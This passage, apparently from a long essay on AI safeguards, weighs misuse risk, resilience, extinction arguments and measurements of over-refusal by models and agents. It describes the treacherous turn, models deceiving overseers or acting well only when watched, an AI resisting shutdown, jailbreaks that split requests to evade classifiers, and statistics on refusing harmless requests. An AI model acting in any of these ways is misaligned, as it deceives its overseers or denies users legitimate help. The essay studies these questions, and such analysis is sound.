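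To apply the procedure to a safeguard instead of a release, one estimates how much more harm people could do with the unrestricted model than with the restricted one and every other available tool. The restricted model isn't perfectly safe either. If attackers can easily get around a safeguard, removing it adds little risk, however dangerous the model is.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found six incomplete. Those six didn't establish an added risk, but they didn't rule one out either, and the researchers are careful to say that being incomplete doesn't make the studies wrong. The framework has no step for weighing benefits against harms or for counting what people lose if a developer withholds a model, and it can't address dangers that nobody has thought of. The researchers explicitly left out scenarios in which AI takes over.

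### Why the measuring is hard

Prevented harms leave almost no evidence. When a classifier stops an attacker, the developer sees one flagged request among thousands, and nothing in it proves that the attack would have gone ahead or succeeded. The people who would have been harmed don't know they were in danger. The "invisible graveyard" argument is about people whom caution harms without anyone noticing, but caution also saves people without anyone noticing, and this makes safeguards look less valuable than they are.

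Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, one of the main public records, takes its cases from news reports, so it mostly contains incidents that journalists noticed and found interesting.

Rare disasters also leave too little data. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. But even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would be 0.72⁹, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, those nine flights alone couldn't rule out a failure rate of more than one in four. Ruling out a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe in the same way would take about 300 years without one, and the AI would have to stay the same throughout.

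The benefits of AI are hardly better measured than the harms. Narayanan and Kapoor say that there is "no reliable way to quantify" what people forgo when policies restrict AI. They cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The high estimate is seven times the low one, and both cover all use of AI at work. The answers that safeguards block are harder to value because they don't exist. Critics who ask defenders of safeguards to prove harm should therefore expect a similar demand for evidence of the lost benefits.

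Even perfect figures would leave a problem, because the people who gain are often not the people who get hurt. A man who makes a fake sexual image of a colleague gets whatever he wanted from the tool, while she may never have used it. She can reasonably object to having her harm weighed against his benefit. Safeguards have a similar problem in the other direction. When a classifier blocks a scientist's question, the scientist bears the whole loss, while the added safety is spread thinly over everyone else. Comparing totals, however accurate, can't settle how much one group should bear for another.

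### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people respond to all this uncertainty by relaxing. In March 2023, Scott Alexander named this mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. The conclusion doesn't follow, because if we have no idea what will happen, we also have no idea whether it will be fine.

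Alexander was attacking an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution ("MR"). In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) pointed out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw the consequences. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He thought society should go ahead with AI.

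Alexander considered three ways this could be a sound argument. One is that inventions have almost never threatened to kill everyone, so the starting estimate of that risk from AI should be very low. He replied that the estimate depends on what AI is compared with. Humanity has survived a hundred major inventions, but by his account each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, and AI could belong in either group.

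Another candidate is that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Alexander imagined a spaceship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, and one could extend the list until killing everyone was one possibility in a hundred. That wouldn't make the risk 1%, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely.

The last candidate is that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compared this with the early days of the coronavirus, when, as he tells it, doctors said there was no evidence that it spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question. He thinks people without proof still have to make a best guess, and his own was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction.

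Cowen called this a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI was coming anyway. He said Alexander had also left out competition with China, the possibility that people can't make AI safer until they see more of it, and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that no one can put a probability on.

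Cowen is right that his essay contained more than the fallacy. He expected great upheavals, thought the good would considerably outweigh the bad, and had funded some work on alignment. His main argument for going ahead was that the stable world people wanted to protect was ending with or without AI, so they might as well get the benefits. Deep uncertainty about AI doesn't refute this argument.

But Alexander is right that if no one can assign a probability to extinction from AI, Cowen had no basis for calling it "a distant possibility". A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* pointed out that real uncertainty should make optimists more worried and pessimists more hopeful.

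Alexander goes too far the other way when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the color of a ball in an urn can't give 50% each to red, blue and green. The probability depends on how one divides the possibilities, which is the fault he found in counting scenarios. His 33% doesn't rest on this rule, though, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question for a long time.

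Cowen's strongest point, that AI may be impossible to stop, also has limited force against safeguards, because a company can change a classifier's threshold. Both critics and defenders of that threshold can commit a version of the fallacy when they appeal to uncertainty. They go from "we can't estimate the harm" to "unblock it" or "block it" without explaining why uncertainty supports that choice.

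Some of the uncertainty may shrink. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Transformer (2026) that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, but that researchers had since seen early signs of deception and cheating in some advanced models. This is evidence about how models behave and doesn't yet provide a figure for H.

### Resilience as an alternative

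Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from the lack of good estimates. They would choose policies that help however large the harms turn out to be, rather than rely on a calculation nobody can do. Their main recommendation is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

They think the model is the wrong place for the main defense because it often lacks the context. For example, an attacker who wants to trick a company's employees into giving away their passwords might ask one AI session to summarize public profiles and another to write a persuasive email. Neither task is malicious by itself, and a marketing department might ask for both. A model that accepts such requests will sometimes help the attacker, but refusing them will frustrate the marketers. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better, and they also work against an attacker who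 uses no AI.

For biological weapons, the equivalent defenses include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These defenses reduce H in the decision rule, the harm an attack would do or its chance of success. This makes blocking less valuable and the exact value of p less important.

Some forms of resilience are riskier to pursue than others. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that early warning systems, research on risks and protection for whistleblowers would help however AI develops. They also favor competition and open models, but concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

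Their emphasis has since shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want a broad range of defenses, of which making models behave is only one, and they say that resilience, now the most neglected, "must become central". They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so defenses that depend on keeping them scarce would fail. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and their new research organization plans to measure specific benefits and harms.

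Resilience only helps once somebody builds it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government has a poor record at it. A better policy on paper doesn't protect a hospital that still runs old software. Some harms are also hard to defend against downstream, as Kapoor and colleagues found with fake sexual images.

Resilience should make safeguards less necessary, but that is a weak reason to remove them before the other defenses are in place. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse can slow down casual attackers, and that restricting access to advanced systems may help in the short run. They estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction gives defenders only months, and its value depends on how they use that time.

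### Acting before the evidence is in

A developer has to set the threshold now, but can choose a setting that is easy to change and that the developer can learn from. Suppose the looser and stricter classifiers from the earlier example both run on every request, but only the stricter one's decisions take effect. They disagree on 8,500 requests in every million. Experts could read a sample of these and estimate what the lost answers would have been worth, without giving anyone a dangerous answer.

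The same exercise would reveal very little about the harm. On average, only 0.4 of those 8,500 requests are harmful, and an expert might not recognize a harmful one. A live trial that loosened the rule for some users would have the same difficulty, and it would also give those users real answers. If an answer proved harmful, the developer could restore the old threshold but couldn't take the answer back. Live trials therefore make most sense where the worst outcome is modest, as with coarse jokes or simple hacking exercises.

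Staged release applies the same idea to a whole model. A developer can start with a small group, watch what happens, and widen access while it can still reverse course. Releasing the weights should come last, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. The early stages can give defenders time to fix their systems, but they are a poor test of misuse. Forty carefully chosen security organizations will probably behave well, and we would learn little from that about what a criminal would do.

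Information about attackers has to come from elsewhere, such as incident reports, investigations of banned accounts, and uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Requiring reports is much easier to justify under uncertainty than a ban, because less is lost if the danger turns out to be small. Even the seventeen researchers who wanted strong evidence before any highly committal policy called for incident reporting and monitoring.

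The classifier discussed earlier catches 9.9 harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones in every million, and each lost answer is worth a dollar. Suppose the developer thinks the damage each harmful request would have done is equally likely to be $100 or $5,000. At $100, the safeguard loses about $9,010 per million requests, and at $5,000 it gains about $39,500. The average is a gain of $15,245, so a developer who has to guess should keep the safeguard.

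A study that revealed the true figure would let the developer drop the safeguard in the $100 case and avoid the loss. Since that case has a 50% chance of being true, the study is worth about $4,505 per million requests, or $4.5 million over a billion requests. Chatbots handle requests on that scale, so even an expensive study could pay for itself.

If the two possible figures were $2,000 and $5,000, the same study would be worth nothing to the developer, who would keep the safeguard either way. Research is most valuable where a plausible result would change the decision. That favors studying subjects where the decision is close, such as routine laboratory methods and common security tools, before spending more on subjects already known to be dangerous, such as nerve gas.

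## The view that a risk of extinction changes the question

Some people who think AI could kill everyone also dislike many of the restrictions in today's chatbots, or at least don't want to defend them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* soon after ChatGPT came out. In it he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at about 10–20%. He wanted developers not to deploy any system with a significant risk of killing everyone, but in his role as an alignment researcher he took no side on whether chatbots should write sexual content or comment on politics.

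Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects to some of the everyday rules. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 in the company's chat app followed the self-harm policy 96% of the time, up from a previous high of 85%. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Mowshowitz calls 96% "too high" because he thinks the best answer breaks the policy at least 5% of the time. But he also asks there for stricter thresholds on AI that can automate AI research.

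People with this view think that the word "safety" now covers unrelated problems, that trial and error doesn't work when a mistake could cause extinction, and that petty restrictions use up the goodwill needed for serious ones.

### Two meanings of safety

Christiano defines an aligned system as one that is "trying to do what their designer wants them to do". By this definition, if a developer forbids rude jokes, a chatbot that refuses to tell one is aligned and a chatbot that tells one anyway is not. Whether to forbid the jokes is a separate decision, and Christiano would let developers decide it differently and let customers choose between them.

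The worry about losing control is that a system might not do what anyone wants. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the usual argument. People can probably build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, and may build them fairly soon. Unless developers align such a machine's goals with human values, it may develop other goals that it puts ahead of human welfare. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. It could do this without robots by persuading or deceiving people into acting for it.

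A filter on rude jokes or medical questions does nothing about this, since nobody in the scenario has asked a forbidden question. But if users keep getting around the filter, developers can still learn that they don't fully control what the system does, even on trivial subjects.

Biological weapons fit neither category well. A perfectly obedient AI could help someone make one, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, but a pandemic isn't an everyday harm either.

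### When the first error is final

Critics of safeguards favor trial and error because people learn from mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) traces the AI industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things to consumer software, where a failure is usually an inconvenience. A company can fix a photo app after it crashes, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

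Anthropic dropped Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research within 48 hours, but some angry users said the damage was permanent. Mowshowitz told them that if they felt this way about a policy the company had already reversed, they should see why alignment is so hard when developers have to get it right on the first try. The example also helps the critics, because it suggests that trial and error works well for everyday safeguards. A company that can withdraw an unpopular restriction in two days doesn't need to treat it as a matter of survival.

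The argument about final errors also assumes that developers can't learn enough from earlier, smaller errors to prevent the final ones. If weak AI systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, developers can learn from failures that everyone survives. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is one reason to doubt that weak and strong systems fail alike. As Häggström explains it, an AI with dangerous goals would hide them until it was strong enough to overpower people, so a long record of good behavior would be little evidence of safety. The early signs of deception that Bengio mentioned make the treacherous turn more believable, but they also mean that researchers can catch some deception while the systems are still weak.

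In a reply to a reader, Christiano said he would first test whether a model could take over if it tried. If it might be able to, and its training could plausibly lead it to try, he would ask the developer to explain why it was confident that this wouldn't happen. He thought GPT-4 wasn't capable enough to raise the issue. He would therefore place the burden of proof on developers only once their systems became powerful enough to raise this concern, and his reasoning doesn't support a ban on rude jokes.

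### The trust that restrictions use up

Christiano worried that companies would use alignment methods to make their chatbots extremely cautious, and that annoyed users would decide this was all alignment meant. These users might then oppose efforts to stop AI from killing people. One reader of his post complained that alignment had already turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Another said that when Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, the backlash pushed people toward training their own models, and at least one person bought a machine with four high-end chips to do so.

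That is only an anecdote, but it describes a real problem for safeguards. Someone who switches to an unrestricted model to avoid a filter on nudity also avoids any filter on weapons.

Mowshowitz made a similar point in 2026, writing that "overkill countermeasures make safety more unpopular". He thought suspicion over the hidden limits on AI research did more harm than visible refusals would have done at ten times the rate. But he still advised accepting restrictions, telling readers in June that the practical alternative to losing Fable 5 on about 5% of their requests was losing it on all of them. In July, after the government had forced Anthropic to take the model down and then allowed it back with tighter filters, he called the new filters "really stupid" in *Fable 6 The Return of the King* (2026) and gave the same advice. This was sound in July, when the choice was between a restricted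 model and no model, but less convincing in June, when Anthropic was setting the threshold itself and could have chosen a looser one.

He had tried to explain the politics behind these fights in a 2023 essay, *The Dial of Progress*. He couldn't understand why Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen, whom he considers highly intelligent, were making such weak arguments about the risks of AI. His theory was that they thought public debate could move only a single dial, up for more housing, energy, science and AI, or down for less of all of them. Any warning about AI, however narrow, would then work against progress in general. Someone who believes this should cheer for progress in public, whatever the merits of each argument, and leave the danger of extinction to work behind the scenes.

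Mowshowitz thought this theory was incomplete but partly true. He recalled that during the coronavirus pandemic, people mostly fought over whether to have more or fewer restrictions, though those who cared about details did get somewhat more sensible rules on masks and outdoor activities. He would much prefer separate dials, so that a country could build more houses while holding back research that makes viruses more dangerous. If there were only one dial, he would turn it all the way up, even though AI might then kill everyone. He also thought a richer and calmer society would make better decisions about AI.

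He proposed a trade in which people worried about extinction would campaign harder for housing, energy and the everyday benefits of AI, and enthusiasts for progress would do the same instead of dismissing the danger with bad arguments.

The claim about trust depends on the dial theory being partly true. If people judged every restriction separately, an irritating filter on jokes wouldn't reduce support for a filter on pathogens. But if they could move only one dial, removing the joke filter would weaken the pathogen filter too. Dropping the petty restrictions therefore helps only if people connect them somewhat with the serious ones but can still tell them apart. Some specialists clearly can tell them apart. Understanding AI reported that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the hidden limits on AI research "shockingly hostile". Yet according to Mowshowitz in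 *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Ball accepted Fable 5's other restrictions as crude but basically necessary for now.

### Which safeguards the extinction argument can defend

The table below gives a rough judgment of which risks each safeguard could reduce.

| Safeguard | Offense | Harm to individuals | Mass-casualty misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Yes | Yes, on subjects such as self-harm | No | No |
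| Biology and cyber classifiers | No | Some, such as theft by hackers | Yes | Very little |
| Limits on AI research use | No | No | Only by slowing stronger models | Perhaps, if they slow the whole field |
| Delayed release | Until release | Until release | Yes, if defenders use the time | Little, since the developer still has the model |
| A pause in building stronger systems | No | No | New dangers only | Yes, if all leading developers stop |

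The risk of extinction can't justify content filters, but some are still worth having because keeping a chatbot from encouraging suicide can save a life. A developer has to justify such a filter by what it does for the people it protects, and also has to count the people it fails to help.

The extinction argument applies better to biology classifiers, since an engineered pandemic could kill a large part of humanity. That risk justifies blocking the most dangerous material, but it doesn't automatically justify the safety margin around it, where Anthropic blocks content that is "very likely benign". Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, TheZvi, that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggers the switch to a weaker model. Anyone who defends that breadth by citing the risk of extinction has to argue that blocking these extra questions makes a catastrophe noticeably less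 likely.

The argument from extinction risk applies to less of cybersecurity, because most hackers want money or data, although an attack on a power grid or a hospital network could kill many people. Anthropic trains its classifier to distinguish four categories of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign.

Of the table's restrictions on ordinary users, only the limits on AI research are meant to prevent a loss of control. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that recent models can "accelerate their own development". If AI improves faster than people learn to control it, slowing that improvement could help. But the limits apply to Anthropic's customers, not to Anthropic itself. They make a loss of control less likely only if they hold back developers who would be more reckless than Anthropic, or if Anthropic doesn't use its larger lead to speed up.

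Delayed release works mainly against misuse, by giving defenders time to fix their systems. It protects much less against an AI that escapes control, because the AI could escape from inside the company that built it.

A pause is the safeguard that best fits the extinction argument, though it has dangers of its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two kinds of danger in a mathematical model. Step hazard comes from rapid jumps in capability, and state hazard comes from running systems at the level they have already reached. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues, falling as researchers learn more about safety. In the model's starting case, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the two hazards contribute equally. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so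 the model is not evidence that the danger is this large.

In the model, what researchers do during a pause matters a great deal. Suppose existing systems carry a 4% risk of catastrophe in the first year. If research halves the annual risk each year, the total risk stays below 8% however long the pause lasts. If research achieves nothing, the total risk reaches about a third after ten years, and a pause that long makes sense only if going ahead would be even more dangerous.

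Mowshowitz sees a political advantage in a pause. After watching the government handle Fable 5, he wrote that a "clean simple big action" is often the only way to get governments to do something halfway reasonable. This is hard to combine with the separate dials he wanted in 2023. If governments can't manage careful, narrow rules, people who fear extinction may have to choose between a blunt rule and trusting companies to restrain themselves.

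### The case for working on present harms

Stephen Casper, who later co-wrote the paper on evidence-based AI policy, replied to Christiano in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*. He agreed that overcautious chatbots could cause a backlash, but he thinks work on present-day AI matters for its own sake and also prepares people for worse dangers. To make self-driving cars safe, for example, engineers need ways to notice when a system meets a situation it can't handle. To improve recommendation systems, they need to find out what users really want, which can differ from what users seem to want. Laws on AI weapons would set precedents for dealing with other kinds of deadly AI.

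Christiano accepts much of this. He says existing systems are useful for testing alignment methods, and he is especially interested in training them to be honest. An AI that invents a fact and defends it when challenged is already a small example of the problem he worries about.

But Casper also welcomes the bureaucracy that rules on present-day AI would create, because it could hinder risky systems. Critics of safetyism fear that same bureaucracy. An agency that started by regulating biased hiring software might one day stop a dangerous model, but it might also delay a useful medical one.

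In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would drop the division between everyday and existential safety. They define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from developing or using AI systems. They contrast this with the "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the term to research on disasters that future systems might cause.

They argue that the same causes produce small and large harms. A language model can write hate speech and bomb instructions because its training data contained both. They add that researchers can run experiments on existing systems and check the results, which is impossible with systems that don't exist. They also worry that if "safety" refers only to future catastrophes, companies can talk about it constantly while resisting rules on what they sell now.

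These are good reasons for researchers to share methods. They aren't reasons to treat the harms alike when setting a threshold, because a hateful paragraph and a working bomb can have the same origin but differ greatly in the harm they do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't claim otherwise. They want people to judge each effort by how much harm it prevents, and say that work on catastrophes should get priority if it prevents the most, though they suspect it won't. Someone could accept their definition and still conclude that filtering rude jokes is a waste of effort.

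Their definition of AI safety also excludes research on using AI to help people flourish, however valuable, though that benefit matters to the critics. If researchers measure the field's success only by harm prevented, that measure gives them no reason to consider what people lose when an AI refuses a request, unless the refusal hurts someone, as when a sick person goes without advice.

It is uncertain how well the lessons carry over to more powerful systems, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that this varies by case. A classifier that catches hate speech can serve as a model for one that catches requests about pathogens, since both read text from people. It is less clear that either would help against an AI that detects when it is being observed and behaves well only then.

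Casper disagrees with Christiano about trust as well. He thinks a bigger cause of backlash is that people worried about extinction dismiss everyone who works on present harms, and he had met several potential allies who felt this way. A reader answered that many of the technologists building AI see those who work on present harms as "annoying scolds", so it might be better to keep a distance from that group. Both could be right, because the same safeguard can win over one group and lose another, and neither of them measures which effect is larger.

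Häggström describes two early studies on whether attention to extinction takes attention away from everyday harms. One found that interest in AI ethics, the field that studies problems such as bias and privacy, grew substantially in 2023 after prominent warnings about extinction. The other was an experiment in which people who had first heard about AI safety concerns became more supportive of dealing with ethical problems. Neither study tested Christiano's fear that annoyance at everyday filters could lead people to oppose serious safeguards.

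### Could safeguards make the final disaster worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, accept that AI threatens humanity but argue that safeguards may make things worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only make her fall from higher up, so the kind thing to do is to refuse.

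Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Certain failure: sooner or later AI will have a safety failure, by which they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
3. Comparison: safeguards raise the level of power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
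4. Common decency: people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't provide the safeguards. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle and invite readers to say which one they would give up. They don't apply it to safety measures in general, since sterilizing a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

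The certainty of failure is an obvious premise to doubt. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne defend it by arguing that all safety measures depend on fallible people, rules or switches, and that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve the closer one comes, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety usually keeps ahead of danger, they say, it will sometimes fall behind. This makes a failure likely in the long run if the risk stays constant, but a risk that shrinks fast enough never adds up to certainty, as in the example of the successful pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that the danger ends at some point, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control helps to align its successors, whereas Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's climber never reaches the top and so is never out of danger.

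The argument can survive without certainty, though. Suppose AI without safeguards is sure to fail early, and that a failure with safeguards would come later and do k times as much damage. If q is the chance that AI with safeguards ever fails, the safeguards make the expected damage from the first failure worse whenever

q × k > 1.

If the later failure would be 50 times as bad, safeguards are worthwhile only if they bring the chance of failure below 2%. If it would be twice as bad, they only need to bring the chance below 50%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful. Better defenses, such as the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would lower this multiple, k. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that such measures can keep up, but they allow that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because the climber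 could use them both to climb and to break her fall.

Recent events give the comparison premise some support. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public only when it thought its safeguards were ready, so the safeguards did put a more powerful system into more hands. But developers don't always need safeguards to keep going. A reader of the abstract that Cappelen and colleagues posted online remarked that developers are rushing ahead without any promising alignment method. If a climber will go up with or without chalk, the chalk adds little to how high she gets. Another reader objected that the main measure people propose against extinction is to pause or stop, which the analogy fits badly. A pause keeps the climber where she is, though it could still lead to a higher fall later if she resumes with equipment that is better but not good enough to save her.

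Even if all this is granted, the argument covers only the first failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, doing so is clearly right, even though it makes the first successful attack much bigger. They reply that real cases are less certain, because the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. That is possible, but if only the town would benefit, losing the village has to raise the town's chance of survival by more than one in fifteen before it saves lives on balance. Even then, many people would refuse to sacrifice the village. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think it is "a bit desperate" to escape the argument by rejecting common decency, but that description doesn't fit an objection to letting thousands of people die as a warning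 to others.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety measure that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster as a warning, nobody acts to stop further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the measure and destroys humanity. They admit that disasters don't always lead to bans. The Hindenburg fire ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. An AI accident would probably lead to a ban only if people saw that AI had clearly caused it and that no simple fix would have prevented it.

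They suggest "accident leveraging", which means using accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, though they don't conclude that anyone should let a particular accident happen. They think this strategy also gives people a reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident to licensing them beforehand. Howard had a similar preference for the opposite reason, because he feared that licensing would keep powerful AI from the public.

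The story works only if people learn nothing from a disaster that didn't happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves say that a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban. If the developer in 2030 published proof of what its system had almost done, the public could be warned without losing the city.

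## How often safeguards block harmless requests

People who agree about the risk of extinction can still disagree about how much today's safeguards burden ordinary users. Researchers can already measure much of that burden by counting the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, testing whether safety training makes a model worse at other tasks, and adding up the computing power and time that the checks require.

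### How over-refusal tests work

Over-refusal tests count how many prompts a system refuses when the prompts sound dangerous but are harmless. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 of them. A typical one asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts that resemble the harmless ones, to catch systems that answer everything. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. It used language models to rewrite harmful requests until they were harmless but still sounded suspicious, and other models to check the results.

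Researchers pick harmless test prompts that look dangerous, so systems refuse them much more often than ordinary requests. Suppose one harmless request in 200 looks dangerous, and a model refuses 30% of those and none of the rest. It would refuse 30% of the test prompts but only 0.15% of ordinary harmless requests. The test doesn't measure how common such requests are, which depends on who uses the model. A toxicology laboratory, for example, will send far more of them than a homework club.

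Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) compares safety classifiers on Alpaca, a set of plain instructions, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table gives the percentage of harmless items that five of the classifiers flagged, first when they read the question and then when they read the answer.

| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.9 / 1.8 | 7.7 / 1.4 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 13.0 / 3.9 |
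| WildGuard | 1.1 / 0.4 | 8.6 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 5.5 / 1.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 10.3 / 4.2 |
| PolyGuard | 3.8 / 21.8 | 8.7 / 1.0 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 15.0 / 10.4 |
| PGuard (one version) | 10.1 / 2.4 | 2.2 / 6.5 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 7.4 / 4.4 |

Every classifier flagged less than 1% of the questions in Alpaca, but the rates on WildChat are often as high as the test rates. The flag rate for "ordinary traffic" can therefore vary widely depending on which dataset represents it. People ask real chatbots for cruder things than Alpaca contains, and some of the WildChat flags may be correct.

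What a classifier looks for affects how often it flags requests even more. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of Anthropic's weapons classifiers so that they flagged 0.1% of WildChat. The classifiers in the table look for many kinds of harm at once, including sexual content and insults, and flagged between 5% and 15% of the WildChat questions. People who complain that safeguards block too much may be annoyed by the broad classifiers and rarely encounter the narrow ones.

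### What recent models score

When XSTest was new, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the test's harmless prompts. The leading models now do much better on everyday sensitive subjects. In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on such subjects, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13%, and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. These tests used different prompts from XSTest, so the drop from 38% is only a rough measure of progress. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's over-refusal rates were among the lowest of any recent model.

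Users of a product may meet more refusals than the model's low score suggests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests", but the company ran that test on Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users. Fable 5.1, the public version, is the same model with stricter classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, which include a wide safety margin. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that its predecessor, Fable 5, handed about 8% of the tasks in one general set of tests to a weaker model. Most of those tasks were science questions.

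Scores are much worse in specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave leading models biology research prompts at several levels of risk. Across all levels, the models refused 30.2% of the time and gave only partial help another 15.8% of the time. A partial answer may be nearly as useless to a scientist as a refusal.

Some of the prompts were written as legitimate research requests, and three models refused more than half of these. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of them but 51.9% of the borderline prompts. If it simply had a low threshold for refusing risky prompts, it would have refused the borderline ones more often. The reversal came from four subfields that involve designing things, which suggests that GPT-5.5 was reacting to the subject or the wording rather than the danger, a problem that changing the threshold wouldn't fix.

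AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, have a similar problem. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether models can judge when an agent should go ahead with an action and when it should hold back. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models chose to hold back in 28.1% of the cases where the agent should have proceeded, and to proceed in only 1.0% of the cases where it should have held back. This imbalance is sensible when the action is deleting a company's database, but most of the caution is wasted when the action is saving a draft.

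The 28.1% figure needs the same care as an XSTest score, because an agent at work would meet a different mix of situations from the benchmark's. Of its 106 scenarios, 51 test for too much caution and 25 for too little. But a user who gives an agent a long task can lose more from one needless stop than from a refused question, because the rest of the task has to wait.

### Ability lost in safety training

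Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to danger, a loss researchers call the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". For example, a model trained heavily on refusals might make more mistakes in mathematics, and the user would have no reason to blame a safeguard for them.

Even a small drop in performance from safety training could matter more than refusals because it applies to every request. In a million requests, lowering the share of correct answers by one percentage point would make 10,000 more answers wrong, while a classifier that flags 0.05% of requests would block 500.

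A small experiment in *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some models lose more ability from safety training than others. The researchers trained two small models on examples of refusals and helpful answers. One of them, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, became much better at telling harmful English prompts from harmless ones, improving from 41.8% to 82.0%, but worse at identifying what kind of harm a prompt involved. The other, Tiny Aya Earth, improved at both. These skills are closely related, so the experiment provides little evidence about losses in mathematics or coding, which would hurt users more.

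Developers can avoid weakening a model by leaving it unchanged and putting the safeguard outside it. The classifier in *PGuard* reads a model's internal activity without changing the model or its answers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the extra classifiers on the public version don't reduce the model's abilities for vetted users. The drawbacks are then blocked requests and extra computing, which are easier to measure than lost ability.

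Attackers may also end up with a much less capable assistant when they use a jailbreak to get past a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Its score fell to 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with another, both of which break a request into pieces and disguise the answer. The difference between the two suggests that a clever attacker could find a jailbreak that lowers the score less.

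### Computing cost and delay

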